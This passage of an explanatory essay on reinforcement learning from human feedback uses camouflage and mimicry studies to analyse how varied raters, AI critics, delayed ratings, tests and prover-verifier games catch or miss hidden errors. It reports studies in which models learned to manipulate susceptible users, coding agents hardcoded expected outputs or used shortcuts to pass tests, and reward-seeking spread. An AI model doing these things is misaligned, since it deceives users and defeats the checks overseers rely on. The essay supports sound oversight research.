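An error would return if a developer retrained the reward model only on the newest ratings. Once the error has become rare, the newest outputs contain few examples of it, so the new reward model may never learn to penalize it. Similarly, the striped salamanders lost their advantage when the jays began meeting them more often than plain ones.

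Researchers could run the salamander experiment on raters with little change. They could give one group a week of reports in which most of the errors are invented sources and a few are wrong sums, and give a second group the reverse. Both groups would then judge the same reports, which would contain equal numbers of each error. If raters form search images, each group should miss more of the errors that were rare in its own week. If both groups miss the same errors, the raters' knowledge and tools matter more than what they have recently seen, and the rows about learned patterns would need revising.

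## Does a more varied group of raters close the gaps?

An insect's mimicry may fool one predator but not another. According to Nature Asia, great tits shown Taylor and colleagues' printed insects learned to tell even good mimics from wasps, but crab spiders, jumping spiders and mantises seemed worse at it. In Popular Science's *Flies disguised as wasps can’t fool birds*, Taylor says that poor mimics sometimes survive because "they can get away with it", depending on "what their main predators are". A fly hunted mainly by spiders can apparently be a cruder mimic than one hunted mainly by birds.

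For language models, this suggests that adding raters who notice different things should remove some of the errors that the original raters miss. The more of those errors the new raters also miss, the fewer will be removed.

### Does the variety of predators matter?

In *Global selection on insect antipredator coloration* (2025), Medina, Exnerová and colleagues pinned 15,018 paper moths to trees in 21 forests on six continents. Some moths were brown like bark, some had the orange and black warning colors of many real moths and butterflies, and some were an equally conspicuous turquoise and black. Each held an edible mealworm. Over eight days of trials, birds attacked about 22% of the moths.

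No color was safest everywhere. The intensity of predation, which the researchers measured by putting out mealworms without paper moths, had the largest effect. Where predation was intense, orange moths were at first up to 50% more likely to be attacked than the others, probably because competition pushes birds to try prey that might be poisonous. Brown moths did worse in brighter forests. Where real camouflaged moths and butterflies were common, the risk to brown moths also rose faster over the eight days, which fits the idea that birds there form search images.

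The researchers also surveyed the birds at each site. Neither the number of birds nor the diversity of species affected which color did best, but where more of the birds were insect specialists, attacks on brown and orange moths rose faster than attacks on turquoise ones. The forests differed in many ways, so diet may not be the cause. The moths didn't breed, so the experiment measured which disguises worked but couldn't show how they would evolve. The corresponding prediction for raters is that the number of different groups matters less than whether one group can do something the others can't.

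Predators can also differ in what their eyes detect. Grove snails have yellow, pink or brown shells with up to five dark bands, and biologists have long suspected that birds maintain this variety. But until *Color polymorphism in a land snail Cepaea nemoralis* (Surmacki, Ożarowska-Nowicka and Rosin, 2013), researchers had relied on human vision alone to judge how well the shells were hidden. Birds such as thrushes have four types of color receptor, one sensitive to ultraviolet light, while people usually have three.

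Surmacki and colleagues measured the light reflected by 105 snail shells, plants and soil, then calculated the contrast a bird would see. Against green plants, plain pink shells stood out less than banded ones. Against soil or dry plants, the four forms they tested didn't differ significantly in contrast. The study shows why a person's judgment of what is well hidden can't simply replace a bird's. It doesn't show that birds and people would miss different snails, because no birds hunted the snails and the researchers didn't run the same calculation for human eyes.

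Their paper also describes a theory about where each kind of camouflage should evolve. If a habitat has large, distinct patches, selection should favor specialists that each match one patch. If the patches are small and mixed together, animals keep crossing between them, so selection should favor forms that are hidden about equally well in all of them. For a language model, different groups of raters are like different patches. If the model has no information about who will judge an output, training should favor errors that all raters miss. If it has that information, it may learn a different error for each group.

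### Misses that overlap

Suppose three raters each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same error only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if 20% of errors are invisible to everyone and each rater independently misses 12.5% of the rest, each still misses 30%, yet all three miss about 20%. The invisible errors are a shared blind spot, a kind of error that all or nearly all raters in a group miss.

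| Number of raters | Errors they all miss, if misses are unrelated | Errors they all miss, with the shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

A developer who tests raters one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because each rater's score is the same in both. Having two raters judge the same set of known errors would distinguish them, because both raters would miss the same 9% of the errors in one case and the same 21% in the other.

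The errors have to be known in advance, though. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A developer could estimate the number of errors the same way, from how many two raters both catch. Suppose there are 100 errors. In the second case, each rater catches 70, and about 61 of these are the same. The standard formula then gives an estimate of 70 × 70 / 61.25 = 80 errors in total. This leaves out the 20 that no rater can see, which can be counted only by planting them or checking the outputs by some other means.

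When raters share a blind spot, adding a less accurate rater who doesn't share it can help more than adding a more accurate one who does. Suppose the third rater has a 50% chance of missing any error, including those the other two can't see. The three together then miss 10.6% of errors, about half as many as they would if the third rater missed only 30% but shared the blind spot. Similarly, even a mediocre biology student would have helped the twelve people who accepted the wrong account of meiosis in the EduPanel study more than a thirteenth person with their own background.

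Real groups seem to be more accurate than individuals, but the gain varies with the questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people to difficult questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the 952 questions in their main test, individuals were right 43.5% of the time and the majority answer from about three people was right 49.9% of the time. On one set of factual questions that people could research, the gain was 11 percentage points.

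On Web of Lies, a question set about deception, individuals and majorities were both right 73.3% of the time. If each person had been right with that probability on every question, independently of the others, the majority would have been right at least 82% of the time. A shared blind spot would produce this gap, but the gap is only about five of the 60 questions, so the evidence is weak.

### Pooling can drown out the people who know

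Suppose five equally large groups compare a correct summary of a lease with a flawed one. Four of the groups can't tell which is better, so they choose each half the time. The fifth group, property lawyers, prefers the correct summary 90% of the time. If the developer pools all the comparisons, the correct summary wins 58% of them. The pooled preference is much weaker than the lawyers' but still favors the correct summary.

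Now suppose the lawyers are still 20% of the raters and their opinion hasn't changed, but the other four groups find the flawed summary more attractive and choose it 65% of the time. The correct summary then wins only 46% of the pooled comparisons, so training rewards the error.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled comparisons and the two summaries start out equally likely. Training then has the following effect, where k is again the optimization pressure.

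| How often the four groups prefer the correct summary | Pooled preference for the correct summary | Flawed summary's share at k = 3 | At k = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 58% | 28% | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 46% | 62% | 81% |

More optimization pressure makes up for the diluted signal in the first row but makes the problem worse in the last. Training on the lawyers' ratings alone would have reduced the flawed summary to about 0.1% at k = 3.

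A developer could recruit more lawyers, but in the last row they would have to make up more than 27% of the raters to outvote the others. The developer could also fit a separate reward model for each group and average the scores. This gives the lawyers' strong preference more weight than simple voting does, but the flawed summary still comes out slightly ahead. Adding informed raters therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the result also depends on how the developer combines their judgments with everyone else's.

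### What happens if one objection is enough?

Another way to combine verdicts is to reject an output if any rater objects. This protects an informed minority from being outvoted, but it lets a single mistaken objection reject a correct answer. Suppose each of three raters misses 30% of errors, as before, and rejects 10% of correct answers, at random.

| Rule | Errors accepted, if misses are unrelated | Errors accepted, with the shared blind spot | Correct answers rejected |
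| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater decides | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 23% | 3% |
| Any one of three can reject | 3% | 20% | 27% |

If raters' misses are unrelated, letting any rater reject an output removes nearly all the errors. With the shared blind spot, it removes only a few more than a single rater would. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Letting any of three raters reject an output would catch about five more errors than using one rater, but it would also reject about 162 more correct answers.

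False alarms can also distort training. Random ones lower the scores of correct answers and convincing errors equally, leaving their balance unchanged. But raters may be more likely to object to a surprising truth than to a familiar mistake. In the extreme case, where 27% of correct answers draw an objection and the familiar mistake never does, the mistake scores 1 and correct answers average 0.73. At k = 3, training would then more than double the ratio of mistakes to correct answers.

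The benefit can still be large when the new raters know something the others don't. In the original worked example, training with k = 3 cut errors to 16% of outputs. Hidden errors were 10% of the base policy's outputs. Suppose a second group of raters can recognize 70% of these hidden errors, raises no false alarms, and can reject outputs.

With the more varied group, errors then fall to 7.5% of outputs, less than half the rate with the original raters. However, errors that neither group can see rise from 3% of outputs to 4.6%, and now make up 62% of all errors, up from about 8%. More optimization pressure can't bring the total error rate below 4.8% with the varied group, or below 14.3% with the original raters.

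### When the model can tell raters apart

These calculations assume that the same behavior has to satisfy everyone. If the model can tell people apart, it can treat them differently, like the specialist forms that match separate patches of habitat.

Williams and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

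Being outnumbered doesn't protect these users if the model can recognize them. Suppose a manipulative reply scores one point more than an honest one with susceptible users and one point less with everyone else. Using it on everybody would lower the model's average score by 0.96 points, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn to avoid it. But if the model can tell from the conversation which kind of user is present, it can gain a point by using the reply only on susceptible users. At k = 3, the reply's probability relative to an honest one rises 20-fold in those conversations. The model learns this more slowly when susceptible users are rare, because fewer samples include them, but it still learns to manipulate them.

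The behavior is also easy to overlook. If it appears with only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of it, and the behavior would barely change the average satisfaction score.

Paid raters differ from these simulated users because they usually judge replies to somebody else and the model isn't told who they are. But the topic can indicate who is judging. If nurses always judge medical answers and accountants always judge financial ones, the model can learn to make medical errors that nurses miss and financial errors that accountants miss, without representing either group. Matching raters to their expertise is still sensible, since a nurse will catch many medical mistakes that an accountant wouldn't. Having someone with different training judge some of the same answers would probably help too, though the experiment with simulated users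 didn't test this.

### Are AI judges different enough?

Developers can also try to get variety by combining several reward models, as in the ensemble experiments described earlier. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when only the later training differed. But even these ensembles didn't eliminate over-optimization, because some errors earned high scores from every member. These models are old, but the ensembles failed for the same reason as in the calculation with three raters.

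Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges favored models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. An AI judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will tend to approve those mistakes.

People might make better partners for an AI judge than another AI would. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 people and 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was lying or an agent's plan was safe. They compared the most common answer among three people with answers from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

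People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

Errors by people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Sonnet and Gemini. If two judges each miss 30% of errors, as in the earlier example, 9% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, 17.6% at a correlation of 0.41, and 21.6% at 0.60. A human judge therefore adds more to an AI judge than a second AI does, but much less than an independent judge would.

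Xu and colleagues found less room for improvement. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of their main test questions, 19 percentage points more than people's majority answers. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Combining human and model answers by confidence raised accuracy by just 0.4 points.

If human and model mistakes were unrelated, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 22% of questions in Shi and colleagues' study and 16% in Xu and colleagues'. The actual shares were lower, at 12.7% and 8.9%. Part of the overlap in mistakes may be because some questions are hard for everyone. The shares also depend on the choice of questions. Shi and colleagues deliberately used tasks on which models scored below 70%, so their figures don't describe how often people could correct a model in everyday use.

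### Knowing whom to believe

In practice, nobody has the ideal referee who knows which judge is right. Shi and colleagues tried to approximate one by using the confidence of people and models to choose between their answers. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than with the better judge alone.

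Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement among the three people scored 0.64. A developer could instead have someone review the questions on which people and the AI disagree, which in this study would be at least 28% of them. On another 22%, people and the AI were both wrong, and a reviewer would see those questions only if the wrong answers differed.

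Giving people AI assistance could also remove the difference that makes them useful. In one method Shi and colleagues tested, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, usually with suggested answers filled in.

| | People's accuracy where the model was right | People's accuracy where the model was wrong |
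| --- | --- | --- |
| Three answers from Sonnet | Rose by 7.3 points | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Question split up by Gemini | Rose by 11.5 points | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's answers and 64.5% with Gemini's help. A developer who looked only at these totals wouldn't notice that people had stopped making many of their useful corrections. Without help, people recognized 89.7% of one set of detailed but unsafe plans for an AI agent, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's help.

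Seeing alternatives didn't prevent this. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the differences between conditions. But Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on questions where GPT-5-mini was uncertain. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

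Raters who all use the same AI assistant may be less varied than they look. An AI critic that points to evidence without giving a verdict, for example, may be less damaging, since raters can check the evidence themselves.

Both studies also measured people against models that hadn't been trained on the combined verdicts. If a developer rewarded only answers that both people and an AI judge accepted, training would favor errors that get past both. People and the AI judge would then probably share more of their mistakes on the trained model's answers than they did in these tests.

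### Variety favors errors that work on everyone

A more varied group of raters also changes which errors training rewards. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 with each of five groups of raters. One kind of error appeals to the first group's tastes and scores 1.2 there, but 0 with the other groups. A second kind, such as a plausible wrong answer in a confident tone, scores 1.05 with every group. If training uses the average score across the five groups, the first kind of error scores only 0.24, but the second still scores higher than the correct answer.

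If the model were trained on the first group alone, it would mostly learn the first kind of error. At k = 10, the ratio of that error to correct answers would have grown by a factor of 7.4. When the model is trained on all five groups, the first error averages only 0.24 and disappears. The second error still scores higher than the correct answer, but its ratio to correct answers grows by a factor of only 1.6. In this example, training on the varied group does much less harm, but the remaining error fools raters in every group.

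In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a reinforcement learning framework that makes a related prediction. For the same amount of computation, more varied training should favor strategies that work across many tasks. Reasoning about what earns reward is one such strategy, and solving the task properly can be another.

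An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives conditions under which reward-seeking should take over. Thinking about reward has to improve the model's score on average, and what the model learns from this has to carry over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer such thinking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is thinking about reward. The author calls this assumption unrealistic and proposes testing the predictions on small language models.

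Both works are about varied training tasks, so applying them to varied raters is an extrapolation. If it holds, mixing raters should reduce the reward for narrow tricks and increase the reward for inferring who is likely to be judging. That would partly undo the benefit, because a model capable of this inference could tailor each answer to the likely rater instead of having to satisfy all raters at once.

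### Which differences between raters matter?

The best evidence that variety helps is for raters who differ in knowledge, as in EduPanel and in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where more skilled programmers fixed more silent defects. But people with the same training can also learn to ignore the same things, which may be why fingerprint analysts overlooked a gorilla. A panel of experts from a single field could therefore miss some errors that an outsider would see.

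Raters can also differ in how they check. Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect were looking in the wrong place, so someone who knew no more than they did but used a different method could have caught it.

Giving each rater a single kind of error to look for adds variety, but it doesn't always catch more errors. Suppose a rater catches 70% of errors when looking for one kind and 40% when looking for three. Three raters who each look for a different kind miss 30% of errors. Three who each look for all three kinds miss only 22% if their misses are unrelated, but 60% if they all miss the same errors. Specializing therefore helps when raters would otherwise miss mostly the same errors. None of the studies described so far tested this.

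Differences of opinion could also help, since someone who doubts a conclusion has more reason to check it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreement varied between datasets, which is indirect evidence that the choice of raters matters. But the datasets also differed in their questions, responses and instructions, so the raters may not be the cause. When raters disagree about values, an objection doesn't necessarily mean someone has caught an error.

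Much less is known about whether demographic variety, such as a mix of ages, sexes and nationalities, reduces hidden errors. None of the studies discussed here varied raters' demographics while keeping their knowledge and methods the same. Demographic variety should help when it brings in relevant knowledge. Someone who grew up in Kenya is more likely to notice a false statement about Kenyan customs than someone who has never been there. But five people from different countries will all miss a wrong notice period if none of them has the lease. There are other good reasons to want a representative group, especially when deciding whose preferences a model should follow.

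Researchers could settle much of this with one experiment. They would plant a few hundred errors in a set of reports, mix in enough correct reports to measure false alarms, and have the same people judge all of them. For every possible group of three people, they could then count the errors all three missed. Comparing groups with similar individual miss rates would show which kind of difference (profession, method, opinion or background) most reduces these shared misses. They would then need to train a model on each type of group's ratings and repeat the test on the model's errors, because a group that does well on planted errors could still share a blind spot that only training would expose.

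## Which changes to the feedback reduce hidden errors?

Developers can change what training selects for by choosing more varied raters, helping raters find errors, asking for ratings later, replacing ratings with tests, correcting the reward for a known bias, or training models to write answers that are easier to check. Each method lowers the score of some hidden errors, but training then favors whichever errors still score well. Developers therefore have to judge a method by the errors that remain as well as those it catches.

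### Helping raters find errors

The simplest change is to give raters more time. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers spent longer on the tasks where they found the silent defect. Raters can still miss errors when they have more time, though. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and others reviewed it. The reviewers typically had five years of Python experience, could run the code and took about fifty minutes per example, but an AI critic caught far more of the bugs than they did. The researchers attribute the missed bugs first to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

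Few developers could pay for fifty minutes of checking on every output, but they could check a random tenth of outputs that thoroughly. If each caught error took one point off an output's score, an error that only thorough checks catch would lower the score by just 0.1 points on average. Raising the penalty to ten points would make the average loss one point, the same as checking every output thoroughly with a one-point penalty. But each false alarm would also take off ten points, and errors that thorough checks miss would still go unpenalized.

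The OpenAI study used RLHF to train a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in an answer. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described each one, so the people rating the critic's comments knew what it should have found. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters couldn't agree on which critiques were good.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that raters had missed. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

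This comparison probably overstates the critic's effect. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged as suspect, and people may accept its criticisms too easily. But the critic did find hundreds of errors in data meant to teach a model what a flawless answer looks like.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer, but they still invented more than contractors without AI help.

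The study didn't test whether ratings made with a critic produce a better model, because that would have required separate and expensive training runs. The researchers warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases. Extending the worked example to a critic that lets raters catch half of the hidden errors shows why consistency matters.

| Which hidden errors the raters catch | Total errors at k = 3 | At k = 6 |
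| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no critic) | 16% | 14% |
| A different half each time | 6% | 1% |
| The same half every time | 10% | 8% |

Both critics would score the same on a test of how many bugs they catch, but the erratic one is much more useful for training, for the same reason that raters' random mistakes do less harm than shared ones.

Later studies suggest that raters' trust in an AI assistant depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters were more accurate when they had an AI assistant for checking facts. They relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it displayed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability.

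The two 2026 studies of human and AI judgment fit this. When GPT-5-mini was unsure and its answer was wrong, 61% of Xu and colleagues' participants still adopted its suggestion. Shi and colleagues tested a method that split questions into parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. On one set of factual questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The effect of assistance also depended heavily on the task. Showing people three possible answers raised their accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness but lowered it by 26 points on another set of factual questions.

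In a debate, two assistants argue for different answers in front of the rater, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier trials, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people didn't make time-limited judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

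Most of these trials used questions about a story, where a debater could settle a point with a verified quotation. In a debate, an opponent might well have exposed the misleading quotations in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. Debate should help less when the judge lacks the knowledge to assess the decisive point, and not at all when neither debater notices the error.

### Waiting for the consequences

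Some errors are hidden only because the rating comes too early. For example, a tenant who relies on a summary that gives the wrong notice period will discover the mistake when the landlord asks for two more months' rent, but the rater will already have approved the summary.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated them instead, in a shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. A customer asked the assistant about products and decided whether to buy one. A language model then simulated what happened next, such as the new television turning out not to have an 8K screen. The customer rated the assistant only after that. A false claim could raise the customer's hopes, but it couldn't change the simulated outcome, which didn't depend on what the assistant had said.

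Another language model played the customer during training. The researchers then tested the two training methods on 200 people, who each interacted with an assistant trained by one of them.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
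| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same ratings for immediate satisfaction, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The difference appeared once people learned what they had bought. Training on delayed ratings also helped somewhat outside the shop, raising the average score on a hallucination benchmark from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly.

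The method does not remove errors whose consequences the rater never sees. In the test with people, only those who bought a product found out whether it met their needs, so advice that wrongly put someone off a good product would have stayed hidden.

The simulator can also make mistakes, even if Liang and colleagues are right that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes because its answers don't affect them. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement cures insomnia, training will reward the assistant for recommending it. In the shop, the simulator only had to look up whether a product had a feature. The researchers acknowledge that advice with long and complicated effects would need something more elaborate.

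### Replacing appearance with a test

An automatic test doesn't score tone, so sounding confident doesn't help a wrong answer pass. But the test can still miss errors in anything it doesn't check. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) mentions an early program-writing system that had to sort a list. The test checked only that the output was in order, so the system returned an empty list.

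A proof checker wouldn't have helped, because an empty list is in order and a proof of this would be valid. The specification also had to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat a biased reward from a test or proof checker as a failure of specification, whereas a biased reward learned from ratings reflects the raters' preferences.

Hiding some of the tests can reveal such gaps. Gabor and colleagues gave AI coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the most shortcuts. On the 145 problems with sound tests, 30 of its programs used a rule of thumb that didn't solve the problem in general, such as solving small cases properly but returning a fixed answer for large ones.

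Most of these programs failed the visible tests. Six passed them, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. The held-out tests were a random sample from the same collection, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. Independently written tests would probably have caught more.

An AI judge that read the code did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed none of the confirmed cases of cheating or shortcuts and raised one false alarm. But there were only 12 confirmed cases in total. People reviewed 27 submissions, nearly all because an automatic method had flagged them, so a shortcut that the tests and the AI judges missed would probably not be counted.

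The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected outputs directly into its program on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. When a test rejects correct answers, honest work may score no better than cheating, so developers need to look for wrongly rejected answers as well as wrongly accepted ones.

AI judges have more trouble with long tasks. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to identify cheating in 5,021 responses and transcripts. The best were right about 93% of the time. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps, and the share of cheating they caught was 25 to 28 points lower.

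Those datasets differed from the others in several ways, so the number of steps may not be the cause. The pattern is still worrying because people also struggle to read long agent transcripts. A benchmark like this can contain only cheating that somebody has already identified or deliberately produced, so it can't measure how well the judges would detect new kinds of hidden errors.

### Subtracting a known bias

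If a developer knows that the reward favors a particular kind of error, they can subtract the advantage. Shapira and colleagues worked this out for agreement with a user's false belief. They looked for the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that would stop agreement from becoming more common than it was in the base policy. The answer is to subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing response:

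penalty = (1/k) · ln(w₁/w₀), or zero if this is negative

Here k is the optimization pressure, w₁ is the average of e^(k·r) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and w₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. If every agreeing response scores 1.2 and every correction scores 1, the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing.

When scores vary, as real ones do, the right penalty depends on the pressure k. In the earlier example, flattering errors usually score 0, but one in a hundred is persuasive enough to score 3, and everything else scores 1. At k = 1 no penalty is needed, because the flattering errors are already becoming rarer. At k = 3 the right penalty is 0.47. A developer who set the penalty at low pressure would have to recalculate it before increasing the pressure.

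The penalty also leaves a problem that total agreement doesn't reveal. In this example, it keeps flattering errors exactly as common as they were in the base policy. But because it penalizes them all equally, the persuasive ones keep their advantage over the rest, and their share of the flattering errors rises from 1% to 99%.

To apply the penalty, the developer must already have noticed the bias, be able to detect agreement automatically, and know which users are wrong, since otherwise the penalty would also discourage agreement with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is often implicit and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They proved that their correction is the smallest one that works but didn't train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar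 penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

People can only build a detector for a bias they have noticed, so this remedy can't help with errors that everyone misses. It is best suited to errors that specialists understand but ordinary raters keep missing.

A simpler step that might reduce the bias at its source is to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people favor agreement partly because they share the mistaken belief in the prompt, which is most likely when they wrote it themselves. They offer this remedy only as a conjecture.

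### Making answers easier to check

The remedies so far change how raters judge an answer. Another is to change the answer so that its errors are easier to see.

Training on correctness alone doesn't reduce hidden errors. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones. The reward didn't depend on human approval, so errors can become harder to catch even without selection by raters.

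The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover.
2. The prover received instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

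The sneaky solutions then became training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a new trick.

People benefited too, although the reward came only from the verifier and the known answers. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they did about as well as they had on the model's solutions before training. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge. Those solutions could serve as planted errors for training critics or testing raters.

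The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone. OpenAI reports that it achieved only half as much improvement. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone. For a user who never checks the work, readable solutions would not make up for 20 more wrong answers in every 100.

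Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem in any way, and the other rewrites the solution for a verifier to check, keeping the same final answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, 57.0% of the solver's answers were right, as were 56.9% of the rewritten solutions. The model in their version of the original game got only 22.3% right, but they think this may be partly because they didn't let it reason before writing its solution.

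The rewriting model has to present the 43% of answers that were still wrong. Its training discourages it from making them convincing, but the rewritten solutions were not tested on people, and nobody has measured whether this training makes wrong answers easier for a person to catch. The rewritten solution may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, so it is evidence about the answer and not about how the solver works.

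Both methods rely on problems with known answers and on a small language model that stands in for people. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training was unstable when this model, the verifier, was too small. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Better settings might reduce this problem, but a capable verifier may be able to check solutions even when they are unclear.

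### Keeping some checks out of training

Once developers train a model on a check, passing it becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, because training removes wrong answers that fail the check but not those that pass it.

Kirchner and colleagues showed this by rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to produce wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed this drop, and some verifiers eventually prevented it for a full training run. But people became no better at judging the prover's solutions, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot study.

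So there is a case for keeping some checks out of training. To see the tradeoff in the worked example, suppose a developer has a second check that catches 70% of hidden errors without false alarms, as the second group of raters did in the earlier calculation. The developer can either add it to training or use it only to measure the finished model, with k = 3 in both cases.

| Use of the second check | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs that the raters or the check can find | Share of errors found |
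| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only for measurement | 16.1% | 11.9% | 74% |
| Added to training | 7.5% | 2.8% | 38% |

The lower error rate is a strong argument for adding the check to training. But the developer would then find errors in only 2.8% of outputs and might think the model much safer than it is. If they keep the check for measurement instead, they get a far more accurate picture of the model's errors, but the model is worse, and users will keep receiving those errors until the developer finds another way to fix the cause.

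A developer with several checks could train on most of them and reserve a few that work differently, such as a slow expert review of a small random sample. When a reserved check reveals a new kind of error, the developer could add examples of that error to training and build a new check to replace the old one. The reserved checks should differ from the training checks in more than their examples, because tests drawn at random from one collection have the same gaps as the rest of it, as the coding agents' shortcuts showed.

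A reserved check can still become less reliable as developers use it to make decisions. Training sixteen versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on the check is best-of-16 selection applied to whole models. This exerts much less optimization pressure than training does, but the winning version's score will tend to be too high. The more often developers use a check this way, the sooner they need a new one.

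Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers may also fail. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on their RLHF-trained model.

### Tasks that nobody can judge well

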